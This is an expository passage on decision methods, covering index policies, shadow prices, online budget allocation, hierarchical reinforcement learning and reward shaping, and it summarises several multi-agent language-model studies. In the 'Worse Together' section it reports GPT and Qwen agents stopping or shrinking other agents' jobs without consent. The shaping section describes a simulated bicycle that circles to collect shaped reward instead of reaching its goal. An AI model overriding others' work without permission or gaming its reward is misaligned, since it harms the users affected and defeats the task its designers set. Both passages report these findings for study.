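Restless problems probably have no efficient exact solution method. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that they are PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method for them would also efficiently solve every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Researchers have therefore looked for policies that are asymptotically optimal as the number of tasks grows. Weber and Gideon Weiss showed in 1990 that Whittle's rule has this property if the mix of task states settles to the same equilibrium from any starting point, a condition that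 is hard to check in practice.

Gast and Narasimha (2024), in *Model predictive control is almost optimal for restless bandits*, avoid the condition by planning a few steps ahead, over and over again. At each step, their method does the following:

1. It calculates the fraction of tasks in each state.
2. It plans the next few steps with a linear program, as if those fractions would change exactly as they do on average.
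3. It carries out only the first step of the plan, with random rounding to get whole numbers of tasks.
4. It observes the new states and plans again.

The average reward per task then falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, plus an error that shrinks as the plan gets longer. If the equilibrium is also unique and stable, the part of the loss that depends on N shrinks exponentially as N grows. In tests, results looked the same whether the plan covered 3, 5 or 10 steps. In one example with an unstable equilibrium, a fixed priority order kept the system moving between two patterns, while repeated planning came very close to the optimum.

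Their proof assumes that the tasks are statistically identical and that a task's starting state eventually stops affecting it. Two copies of a task that start in different states must have some chance of reaching the same state, even if the agent works on one and neglects the other. This excludes tasks that can end in either permanent success or permanent failure. *Model Predictive Control is Almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) extends the approach to tasks that differ.

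### Charging each task for what it uses

Whittle's payment for idleness is a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a shared resource. Such prices can correct the mistake that the workshop with eight hours and two repair jobs made. If the workshop charges each job λ per hour, the thorough method (six hours, earning 10) is worth 10 − 6λ and the quick one (three hours, earning 8) is worth 8 − 3λ. At any price between about 0.67 and 2.67, the quick method is the best choice for each job alone, so the workshop does both jobs and earns 16, the joint optimum.

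The same approach applies to any set of tasks that would be independent if they didn't share a budget. Operations researchers call these weakly coupled decision problems. Suppose the tasks can use a total of B units at each step, and action a on task i earns $r_i(s_i,a)$ and uses $b_i(s_i,a)$ units. At a constant price λ, each task has its own Bellman equation:

$$V_i^{\lambda}(s_i) = \max_a \left\{ r_i(s_i,a) - \lambda\, b_i(s_i,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_i^{\lambda}(s_i')\right] \right\}$$

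The value V of the joint optimum then satisfies

$$V(s_1,\dots,s_n) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda B}{1-\gamma} + \sum_{i} V_i^{\lambda}(s_i)$$

The first term on the right adds back the charge for using the whole budget at every step. A policy that stays within the budget is never charged more than this, so the right-hand side is at least the policy's reward. The inequality holds for every λ ≥ 0, and the λ that minimizes the right-hand side gives the tightest upper bound.

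The workshop has only one period, so its limit is 8λ plus the net value of the two jobs. This is lowest, at 17.33, when λ = 2/3. The workshop can earn only 16 because it can't do a fraction of a job thoroughly. With 300 jobs and 1,200 hours, it could do 100 jobs thoroughly and 200 quickly, and earn 2,600, which equals the limit for that many jobs and hours.

But at that price, both methods are equally good for every job, so the price alone doesn't determine which 100 jobs should get the thorough one. If the workshop used the thorough method for every job, it would need 1,800 hours. Identical decision-makers with identical information are especially likely to have this problem. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine language-model agents that shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. When each agent in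 a group received a different number in its instructions, groups using the models Sol and Gemini both completed 7.25 jobs on average. When all nine received the same number, the averages were 5.12 for Sol and 5.50 for Gemini. The total number of requests for the main resource was almost the same either way, so the improvement came from how the requests were divided among the groups. A third model, Haiku, always asked for the same resource.

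### Setting the price as requests arrive

The right price depends on future demand, which the agent usually doesn't know. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, study an agent that receives T requests one at a time and has a fixed budget for all of them. She sees how much each request would earn and use, and has to decide before the next one arrives. Their method, dual mirror descent, chooses the action with the highest reward after charging for the resource at the current price μ. In its simplest form, it then updates the price:

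$$\mu_{t+1} = \max\left(0,\; \mu_t + \eta\,(b_t - \rho)\right)$$

Here $b_t$ is the amount the chosen action uses, ρ is the budget per request, and η is the step size. Suppose an advertiser has $1,000 for 10,000 opportunities, or 10 cents each, and every ad costs 50 cents. If the price μ is 3, she buys an ad only if it is worth more than $1.50 to her. Each purchase raises μ by 0.4η, and each ad she skips lowers it by 0.1η. The price therefore settles when she buys one ad in five, which spends the $1,000 over the 10,000 opportunities.

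Balseiro and colleagues measure her regret, the gap between her total reward and the best she could have done if she had known every request in advance. If the requests are independent draws from one unknown distribution, her regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so the method is asymptotically optimal. This guarantee assumes that the reward and resource use of each request are bounded, that she can always decline, and that the budget grows in proportion to T. Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly, even if it knows the distribution. They prove similar results for seasonal demand. If an adversary chooses the requests, the method guarantees only a fixed fraction of the optimum, and that fraction depends on how scarce the resources are.

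Better information or stronger assumptions can reduce the loss. Lu, Balseiro and Mirrokni (2020), in *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems*, note that repeatedly solving a linear program can reduce regret to the order of log T, but only for problems where a small error in the price clearly changes the result.

Vera and Banerjee (2019), in *The Bayesian Prophet*, go further for problems with a known arrival process and a limited number of request types. Their policy takes the action least likely to prove suboptimal in hindsight. In one version, it solves a linear program at each arrival, using the remaining budget and the expected number of future requests of each type. It accepts the current request if the solution accepts at least half the requests of that type. Its expected regret stays below a constant regardless of the number of requests or the size of the budget.

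This is consistent with the √T limit because that limit uses a different worst-case distribution for each T, while Vera and Banerjee's constant depends on the distribution and could be large for some. They also cite a proof that a rule can't achieve constant regret if it never adjusts to the remaining budget. Much of the benefit therefore comes from correcting the plan as requests arrive.

### When no prices work

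When a few buyers compete for indivisible items, there may be no prices that lead them to the best allocation. Suppose there are two machines. A large job needs both and is worth 10, while a small job can use either and is worth 6. The large job should get both machines. The small job's owner will stay away only if each machine costs at least 6, but then the pair costs at least 12 and the large job's owner won't pay.

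Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford found a condition in 1982 that rules out such cases. A buyer's preferences satisfy this condition, called gross substitutes, if raising the prices of some items never makes her give up an item whose price stayed the same. The large job's owner violates it, because a higher price for one machine makes her give up the other. If all buyers satisfy the condition, there are prices at which each buyer can have a favourite set of items without two buyers getting the same item, and the resulting division has the highest possible total value. An auctioneer can find approximately these prices by starting low and raising the price of any item that too many buyers want.

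Gross substitutes is a stricter condition than diminishing returns, which doesn't always guarantee that such prices exist. Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti showed in 1999 that gross substitutes is also necessary, in the sense that for any buyer who violates it, there is a set of other buyers, each wanting only one item, with whom no such prices exist.

Complements matter much less when each request is small compared with the total supply. Balseiro and colleagues allow all-or-nothing requests and point out that the gap between the best price-based limit and the true optimum stays below a constant as the number of requests grows. That gap can be a large part of the total for two machines and two jobs, but it is negligible for a data centre with a million small jobs.

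### Where the numbers come from

All these methods let an agent make simple choices one at a time, but they differ in who has to do the other calculations.

| Number or plan | Who can compute it | What it contains about other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman, Gittins or Whittle index | Anyone who understands that one task | Nothing |
| Repeated short plan for restless tasks | A central planner | The fraction of tasks in each state |
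| Best fixed shadow price | A planner who knows every task and the budget | How scarce the resource is overall |
| Price from dual mirror descent | Anyone who can track spending | Past use compared with the budget |
| Repeated plan for arriving requests | A planner with a forecast | The remaining budget and expected demand |
| Market prices for indivisible items | An auctioneer | What every buyer wants at each price |

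An agent that ranks tasks by index doesn't have to plan across tasks, but it still has to plan within each one. Computing the Gittins index of a ten-year project can require looking ten years ahead. A shadow price summarises competing demands in one number, so the agent working on a task doesn't need to know what the other tasks are. Dual mirror descent also removes the need to forecast demand. The advertiser raises the shadow price whenever she spends too fast, which saves money for better opportunities later. This works as long as later opportunities resemble earlier ones.

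### One agent for each user or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when language-model agents share resources without a price or a common ranking. It compared a coordinator, which was a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget of AI tokens too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers had to get their code tested and merged before a deadline. The other two involved urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings. The table gives results as percentages of the best achievable outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other.

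| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Merging code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the token budget reached only 7% and 2% of the optimum. The coordinators also fell far short of the optimum with the token budget, even though each was in charge of everything.

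In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took some action on the jobs, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen, so the main problem with the token budget was not that every agent took as much as it could. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because some of the stopped jobs were less valuable than the ones that replaced them.

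The code-merging experiment comes closest to testing an index. When two pieces of code were both merged, the teams had put the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that dropped the least important piece. With these changes, teams of both models reached 97% of the optimum, more than the coordinator. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead. There were only five runs per scenario, but the size of the improvement suggests the agents had mainly lacked a common ranking. In the token-budget experiment, adding a lead that ranked jobs by value also helped the Claude teams outperform the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

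A ranking would not have fixed the clinic teams' booking failures. In the scenarios where information about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients in time, and for 80% of those patients at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often chose a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, use information from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call raised the teams' success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinators' rates. Much of the teams' original loss therefore came from how each agent handled its own patient. The coordinators did not receive these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better at this task.

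## Splitting a task into subtasks in reinforcement learning

The tasks in the last section affected one another by competing for time or money. A task can also affect the next one by determining where it starts. For example, a robot that has to leave a room and then cross a building starts crossing from whichever door it used.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the task into subtasks, such as leaving the room. The agent learns a policy for each subtask and a higher-level policy for choosing the next one. Each policy then covers a smaller problem, but combining good solutions to the subtasks may not produce a good solution to the whole task.

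### Using a subtask as a single action

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced a standard way to describe subtasks, which they call options. An option has three parts:

- the states in which the agent can start it
- the policy that the agent follows while it lasts
- a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For example, a robot can start the "open a door" option wherever there is a door. It reaches for the knob, turns it, and stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step.

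The higher-level policy picks an option, the agent follows it until it stops, and then the higher-level policy picks again. Sutton and colleagues show that the result is a Markov decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time, so slightly modified versions of the usual planning and learning methods still work. If the agent may choose only from a set of options O, the best achievable values satisfy

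$$V_O(s) = \max_{o \in O} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma^k\, V_O(s')\right]$$

Here k is the number of steps the option takes, r is the discounted reward along the way, and s′ is the state where it stops. The agent compares options as if each were a single action.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. When a planner uses single moves, each round of calculation extends accurate values one step further from the goal. When the goal was in a hallway and the planner used options for walking to the hallways, every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

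But the best policy over a set of options can be worse than the joint optimum. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options could get the agent there only by accident, and an agent that learned with these options alone did worse in the long run than agents that could also make single moves. Keeping the single moves removes this loss but gives the planner more choices, which can slow it down. An agent can also reconsider at every step and switch whenever another option becomes more valuable than the current one. Sutton and colleagues prove that switching this way never lowers the expected total reward.

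### Adding up the values of subtasks

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, showed how to divide the value of a long task among its subtasks. A programmer specifies which subtasks exist and which smaller subtasks or actions each can use. The value of doing subtask a in state s, as part of a parent task i, is then

$$Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)$$

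V(a, s) is the expected reward while the agent carries out a, starting from state s. The completion function C(i, s, a) is the expected reward from the end of a until the parent task i is finished. If a has subtasks of its own, V(a, s) splits in the same way, and so on down to single actions.

Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid. Each action costs 1, and delivering the passenger earns 20. Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi, and the journey to the destination takes seven moves. The value of the whole task is 10, which is the sum of four parts:

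| Part of the task | Value |
|---|---|
| Moving north | −1 |
| Completing the drive to the passenger | 0 |
| Completing the subtask of getting the passenger | −1 |
| Completing the whole task (seven moves, putting the passenger down, and the payment of 20) | 12 |

This division lets the agent ignore facts that don't matter to a subtask. The passenger's destination doesn't affect how to reach the passenger, and when the taxi is driving to a given place, only its position and that place matter. These have 100 possible combinations, compared with 500 states for the whole task. The agent can also use the same driving policy to fetch and deliver the passenger. In Dietterich's experiments, an agent that ignored irrelevant facts learned much faster than a non-hierarchical one.

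### A room with two doors

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal elsewhere in the building in as few steps as possible. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while the far door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. If the robot learns to leave the room as quickly as possible, it uses the near door and takes 13 steps in total, when the far door would have taken 9.

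The policies for leaving the room and for walking from the near door to the goal are each optimal for their own subtask. Dietterich calls the combined policy recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy has the highest total reward of any policy that the hierarchy permits.

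Even the hierarchical optimum can be worse than the joint optimum. If the programmer allows only walking in the subtask of leaving the room, for example, the robot cannot push aside a crate to take a shortcut that reaches the goal in 7 steps.

| Standard | Restriction | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive optimum | Each subtask is optimal by its own rewards | 13 |
| Hierarchical optimum | The policy has to fit the hierarchy | 9 |
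| Joint optimum | None | 7 |

More training doesn't close the gap between 13 and 9. Dietterich proved that his learning method converges to a recursively optimal policy, so a robot that uses it will keep choosing the near door. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers missed this problem because each of their subtasks could end in only one state.

### Telling a subtask what its end states are worth

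The robot will choose the far door if its reward for leaving the room includes the penalty for the rest of the journey. If the programmer adds −10 for ending at the near door and −4 for ending at the far one, the totals are −13 and −9. These figures don't have to be exact, because the robot chooses correctly as long as the far door's figure is more than 2 higher than the near door's.

Dietterich usually had the programmer supply these values. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin had described an automatic method in 1995, which starts with estimated values, solves the subtasks, corrects the estimates and repeats. It reaches the hierarchical optimum, but solving the subtasks repeatedly can take as long as solving the undivided problem.

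David Andre and Stuart Russell took another approach with ALisp, a language for writing programs that leave some choices open for the agent to learn. The value of a choice u in state s has three terms:

$$Q(s,u) = Q_r(s,u) + Q_c(s,u) + Q_e(s,u)$$

Q_r is the reward while the agent carries out u, Q_c is the reward from then until the current subtask ends, and Q_e is all the reward after that. Q_r, Q_c and Q_e are −1, −2 and −10 for a first step towards the near door, and −1, −4 and −4 for a first step towards the far door. The near door looks better by 2 if the agent ignores Q_e, but the far door is better by 4 when Q_e is included. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that an agent can aim for hierarchical optimality in this way and still ignore many irrelevant facts.

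The disadvantage is that Q_e can depend on almost anything. For example, a taxi driver choosing a turn may have to take every later passenger into account. A policy learned with these values can also be wrong in a new setting. If the goal moves so that it is 4 steps from the near door and 10 from the far door, a robot that still heads for the far door will take 15 steps, while one that had learned to use the nearest door would take 7. Dietterich chose recursive optimality because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to share and reuse.

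*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) avoids much of this conflict. Its agent learns where each subtask is likely to end, and the parent task supplies the values of those end states whenever it starts the subtask. In the example, the robot would store the distances to the doors, 3 and 5 steps, and the parent task would supply the remaining distance from each door to today's goal. These values work rather like the shadow prices in the last section, because the robot can choose the better door without information about why it is better.

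The parent task has to supply values only for things that the subtask can change and that matter later. Marthi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who owns shares. The share price may affect her future income, but her driving won't change it, so she can ignore it while driving. If every route leads to the same end state, she can ignore later rewards altogether. When fuel is counted, the end states can differ, because two routes to the same corner can leave different amounts in the tank.

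The method was tested on a taxi problem with two passengers and 15,552 states. An agent that ignored what happened after each subtask learned a slightly worse policy, because it was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places. The agent that learned where subtasks would end did slightly better than one that learned Q_e directly.

A designer can also add selected facts to a subtask's description, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains. If the description of leaving the room includes the robot's final destination, the robot can learn which door to use for each destination. But it then has more to learn, because the subtask has a separate version for every destination.

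### Choosing the next subtask greedily

An agent with a perfect policy for every subtask still has to decide what order to do the subtasks in. *Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zahavy, Hasidim and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that collects n equal rewards from different places and has an option for reaching each one by the shortest path. Moves have predictable results, and the agent discounts later rewards. If it always picks the option with the highest value, it goes to the nearest remaining reward each time.

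This rule obtains at least 1/n of the joint optimum, and in some cases hardly more. Suppose there is one reward to the agent's right and a tight cluster of 99 slightly further to its left. The greedy agent goes right. If the distances are long enough, discounting makes the 99 rewards almost worthless by the time it reaches them, so it gets about a hundredth of what it could have had.

Zahavy and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule that uses only the distances from the agent's current position can guarantee more than 24/n of the optimum for n rewards, or 2.4% for a thousand. Random choices improve the guarantee. Suppose all the rewards are equally far from the agent, but half of them are close to one another. An agent following a deterministic rule might visit all the isolated rewards first, while one that picks its first destination at random has an even chance of finding the cluster.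 When the optimum is a large share of all the rewards, the fraction of it guaranteed by the best of their random rules shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n.

Planners that know the whole map can do much better. Zahavy and colleagues cite an efficient method that guarantees 19% of the optimum for any number of rewards. Every subtask policy is already optimal, so the agent's loss comes entirely from how the higher level chooses among them.

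### When subtasks add up to a good policy

Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, give conditions under which a set of options still allows a nearly optimal policy. They divide the states into groups, such as the rooms of a building. Each option starts in one group and stops as soon as the agent leaves it. Every group must have at least one option that loses at most ε from any state in the group, compared with acting optimally, if the agent acts optimally after the option ends. The best policy over these options then loses at most

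$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent loses at most ε each time it chooses an option, and it chooses at most once per step. The discounted sum of these losses is therefore at most ε + γε + γ²ε + ..., which equals ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 1. If every option lasts at least ten steps, the bound falls to about 0.15 because the agent makes fewer choices.

This condition accounts for the end state. In the two-door example without discounting, an option that always uses the near door has an ε of at least 4, however efficiently the robot walks to that door. The limit is also measured against the joint optimum, so it covers everything lost by restricting the agent to these options.

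Abel and colleagues extend the result to hierarchies with several levels. They assume that neighbouring levels assign similar values to the same policy, and that each level allows a policy nearly as good as the best one at the level below. The possible loss grows with the number of levels. In a blog post about the paper (2020), Abel acknowledges that the conditions require useful knowledge of the environment, which an agent often lacks before it has learned the task. The results apply only to problems with finitely many states and actions. They show that a good policy exists, but not that an agent will find it.

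An agent can perform poorly when it uses a hierarchy that seems to suit its task. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives examples in which the task is compatible with the hierarchy, but an agent that uses it loses reward in proportion to the task's length.

### Learning a repeated subtask once

Many tasks contain the same problem several times. A hotel might have 200 identical rooms, each with 50 positions for a cleaning robot. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wen, Precup and colleagues call two subproblems equivalent if their states match one to one and actions have the same effects and rewards in matching states. Whatever the robot learns in one room then applies to the others.

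They prove a limit on the agent's regret while it learns, averaged over the environments it initially considers possible. The limit depends on the number of states in a subproblem, which is 50 in the hotel, instead of the 10,000 in the whole task. However, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* that the method that achieves this limit doesn't learn a hierarchical policy. The agent needs less experience because it recognises repeated rooms, but it still plans the whole task.

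Wen and colleagues therefore analyse planning separately. For each kind of subproblem, their planner prepares options using different possible values for the exits. This works well when there are few exits and some of these values are close to the true ones. In the two-door example, the planner could prepare one option for when the near door is better and another for when the far door is better, then choose between them once the goal is known.

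### A case where subtasks combine exactly

An agent can combine solutions for different goals exactly in a linearly solvable problem, whereas in an ordinary decision problem it can't find the best policy for a mixture of goals by averaging the best policies for each one. In a linearly solvable problem, the agent moves at random by default, going from state s to s′ with probability p(s′|s). It can choose any other probabilities for the states it could reach by default, but it incurs a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its choice from the default, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.

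Let r(s) be the reward in a state, V(s) the optimal value without discounting, and z(s) = e^V(s). With a suitable choice of units, the Bellman equation becomes

$$z(s) = e^{r(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, z(s')$$

The equation no longer contains a maximum and is linear, so a weighted sum of its solutions is also a solution. An agent can therefore solve a room once for each door and combine those solutions for any goal.

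In the two-door example, suppose that leaving by the near door is worth −3 and leaving by the far door is worth −5, including the charges. The remaining journeys are worth −10 and −4. The combined solution is

$$z = e^{-3}e^{-10} + e^{-5}e^{-4} = e^{-13} + e^{-9}$$

The value is therefore about −8.98, and the robot uses the far door 98% of the time. The value is slightly better than −9 because the penalty is smaller if the robot sometimes uses the near door than if it never uses it.

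In *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems*, Jonsson and Gómez (2016) used such problems to build a hierarchical learner. It clearly outperformed the best existing methods on the taxi task and a task with automated guided vehicles. In 2022, Guillermo Infante, Jonsson and Gómez extended the approach to learn the optimal solution to the whole task. Their agent divides the states into regions, learns a solution for each exit from a region, and combines these solutions using the values of the states on the boundaries. This saves the most work when there are few boundary states and many regions behave the same way.

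The assumptions are strict. The agent must be able to set the probabilities of its next states directly, and the cost of control must have this particular form. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip, for example, can't directly set the probability of slipping.

### Learning both levels at once

The higher level's problem changes while the subtask policies are still improving. An agent might learn that leaving the room takes it to the near door, only for a later version of the policy to take it to the far one. Jonsson and colleagues give two conditions that make learning both levels at once manageable. If a subtask policy is within δ of the best by the subtask's own rewards:

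- it must end in nearly the same states as the best policy, with the probabilities differing by at most 2δ in total
- the reward it collects for the main task must differ by at most δ from what the best policy collects.

A subtask with one end state worth 1 and another worth 0.99 breaks the first condition. A policy that always reaches the 0.99 state is almost optimal for the subtask, but it can leave the agent somewhere completely different from where the optimal policy would.

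In every known example that satisfies both conditions, each optimal subtask policy ends in a single state with certainty. This suggests a simple remedy for the two-door room: making "go to the near door" and "go to the far door" separate subtasks. The higher level will then compare 13 with 9 and choose correctly. However, it will have more subtasks to choose from, and fuel or battery charge could still differ on arrival.

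Jonsson and colleagues prove limits on how many attempts an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. For tasks with rewards that total at most 1, such as reaching a goal, the limit for their hierarchical method is lower than that for a comparable flat method by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. If those states are 100 rooms, the limit is 100 times lower. In the general case, the hierarchical limit is lower only if the number of rooms exceeds the square of the number of steps in a subtask, so ten-step subtasks require more than 100 rooms. The flat method also looks for the joint optimum, while the hierarchical one looks for the best policy it can build from subtask policies that are each optimal for their own rewards.

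### Why hierarchy helps in practice

By the late 2010s, hierarchical agents were solving simulated robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*. They used four tasks in which a four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push blocks out of its way, or push blocks to a target. In their best hierarchical method, the higher level set a new target position every ten steps, and the lower level learned to move towards it.

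One explanation for why splitting a task helps was that the higher level learns more easily because it makes fewer decisions. Nachum and colleagues varied the number of steps that each high-level decision covered during training. On two of the tasks, covering more than one step was crucial, but increasing the number further did not consistently improve results.

Nachum and colleagues then trained a flat agent on experience collected by a hierarchical agent. The flat agent performed about as well as the hierarchical one on every task except the U-shaped corridor, as long as it learned from rewards summed over several steps. Three steps worked best. Most of hierarchy's advantage therefore came from collecting better experience. An agent that tries random joint movements mostly stays where it is, while one that picks random destinations and walks to them sees much more of its surroundings. Flat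 agents given exploration methods based on this idea performed about as well as the hierarchical ones.

The experiment shows that an agent can often do without a hierarchy. It doesn't show that an agent can do without foresight, because the flat agents still learned the long-term value of their actions.

*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that hierarchy helped agents work out which earlier choices had led to a reward, even when its advantages in exploration, generalisation and transfer were removed. This doesn't directly contradict Nachum and colleagues, who tested different tasks and methods and found only that most of the benefit came from exploration. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) uses policies for nearby subgoals to train a single flat policy for distant goals, so the finished agent doesn't need a hierarchy.

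Jonsson and colleagues tested their method on buildings with between 4 and 324 rooms, each a three-by-three grid. The number of attempts the hierarchical agent needed to certify a good policy grew in proportion to the square root of the number of rooms, so the largest building required about 9 times as many attempts as the smallest. The flat method needed far more attempts as the buildings grew, and became too slow to run at 121 rooms. In small buildings, the hierarchical agent took longer than the flat one to certify its policy, although it found a good one sooner. The main test suited the hierarchical method because moves had predictable results and each subtask ended at a known place.

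## Choosing greedily against a far-sighted value function

An agent with accurate long-run values can look one step ahead and still reach the joint optimum, because those values already account for the later consequences of each action. In Nachum and colleagues' experiments, the flat agents that matched hierarchical ones chose one movement at a time, but they had learned each movement's long-run value.

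### Why one step is enough

At γ = 0.9, the can-collecting robot's optimal value is 13.8 with a high battery and 12.4 with a low one. The table shows its choices when the battery is low.

| Action | Reward now | Discounted value of the next state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Wait | 1 | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| Recharge | 0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Once the robot adds the value of the next state, it recharges instead of waiting.

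The same rule is optimal in any Markov decision process with discounting. By the Bellman optimality equation, a state's value equals the highest score available there. Because this holds in every state, if the agent always takes the highest-scoring action, its discounted rewards so far plus the discounted value of its current state always equal, on average, the value of its starting state. The discounted value of the current state shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent's total discounted reward equals, on average, the optimal value of the starting state.

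An agent can also learn the total score of each action directly, and then it doesn't even need to predict the next state.

### Putting the future into the reward

Designers often use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn, but it can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gains 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. The bicycle now gains 2 for a move forward and loses 1 for a move back, so it can gain 1 per round trip forever without reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles around its starting point.

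Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back reduces the reward by an extra 3, so a round trip still loses 2 in total, as it did before the shaping.

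The method works because the added rewards cancel. Over three steps, they add up to

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2\left[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As the number of steps grows, the term for the last state vanishes and only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy's total from a given starting state changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original reward, can make the agent prefer a worse policy in some environments.

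If the designer uses the optimal value function as the potential, the expected shaped reward for an action is its score minus the value of the current state. On a low battery, the robot gets 0 for recharging, −0.24 for waiting and −1.12 for searching. Each number is the difference in expected long-run reward between taking that action and taking the best one, if the robot acts optimally afterwards. The best action always gets 0 and every worse action gets less, so an agent that maximises only its next shaped reward acts optimally.

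With other potentials, shaping preserves the optimal policy only for an agent that still counts later rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates. The potentials are a first guess about the future, which the agent can correct by learning. A fully myopic agent never corrects this guess, so its performance depends on how good the guess was.

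### What an error in the values costs

Suppose the robot's estimates are wrong by 0.14, or about 1%. It values a high battery at 13.65 instead of 13.79, and a low one at 12.55 instead of 12.41. Recharging now scores 12.29 and waiting scores 12.30, so the robot waits on every step once its battery is low. Its expected total from that point falls from 12.4 to 10.

Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas that limits such losses. If no state's estimate is off by more than ε, the agent loses at most

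$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent compares two actions that may lead to different states. In the worst case, it overrates one state by ε and underrates the other by ε, so it can choose an action that is worse by up to 2γε. It can repeat this mistake at every step, for a total discounted loss of up to 2γε/(1 − γ). For the robot, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.14, the limit is 2.52, slightly more than the 2.4 it loses.

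The guarantee weakens quickly as future rewards count for more. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, an error in the value function of 1% of that maximum allows a loss of up to 18% of the maximum. When γ is 0.99, the same percentage error gives a limit of 198%, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 100%.

A small loss in value can also mean complete failure at the task. Singh and Yee warn of this in tasks where only reaching the goal matters. At γ = 0.9, a goal worth 1 that is 50 steps away has a value of about 0.005, so an agent that never gets there loses only about 0.005. Singh and Yee also point out that the theorem doesn't show how to get good estimates.

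Much larger errors can be harmless if they don't change which action scores highest. If the robot underestimated the value of both battery levels by 3, it would still recharge.

### Looking a few steps further

With the same faulty estimates, the robot makes the right choice if it looks two steps ahead, because it calculates the first two rewards correctly and uses its estimates only for later rewards. Recharging and then searching scores 12.4, while the best plan that starts with waiting scores 12.1.

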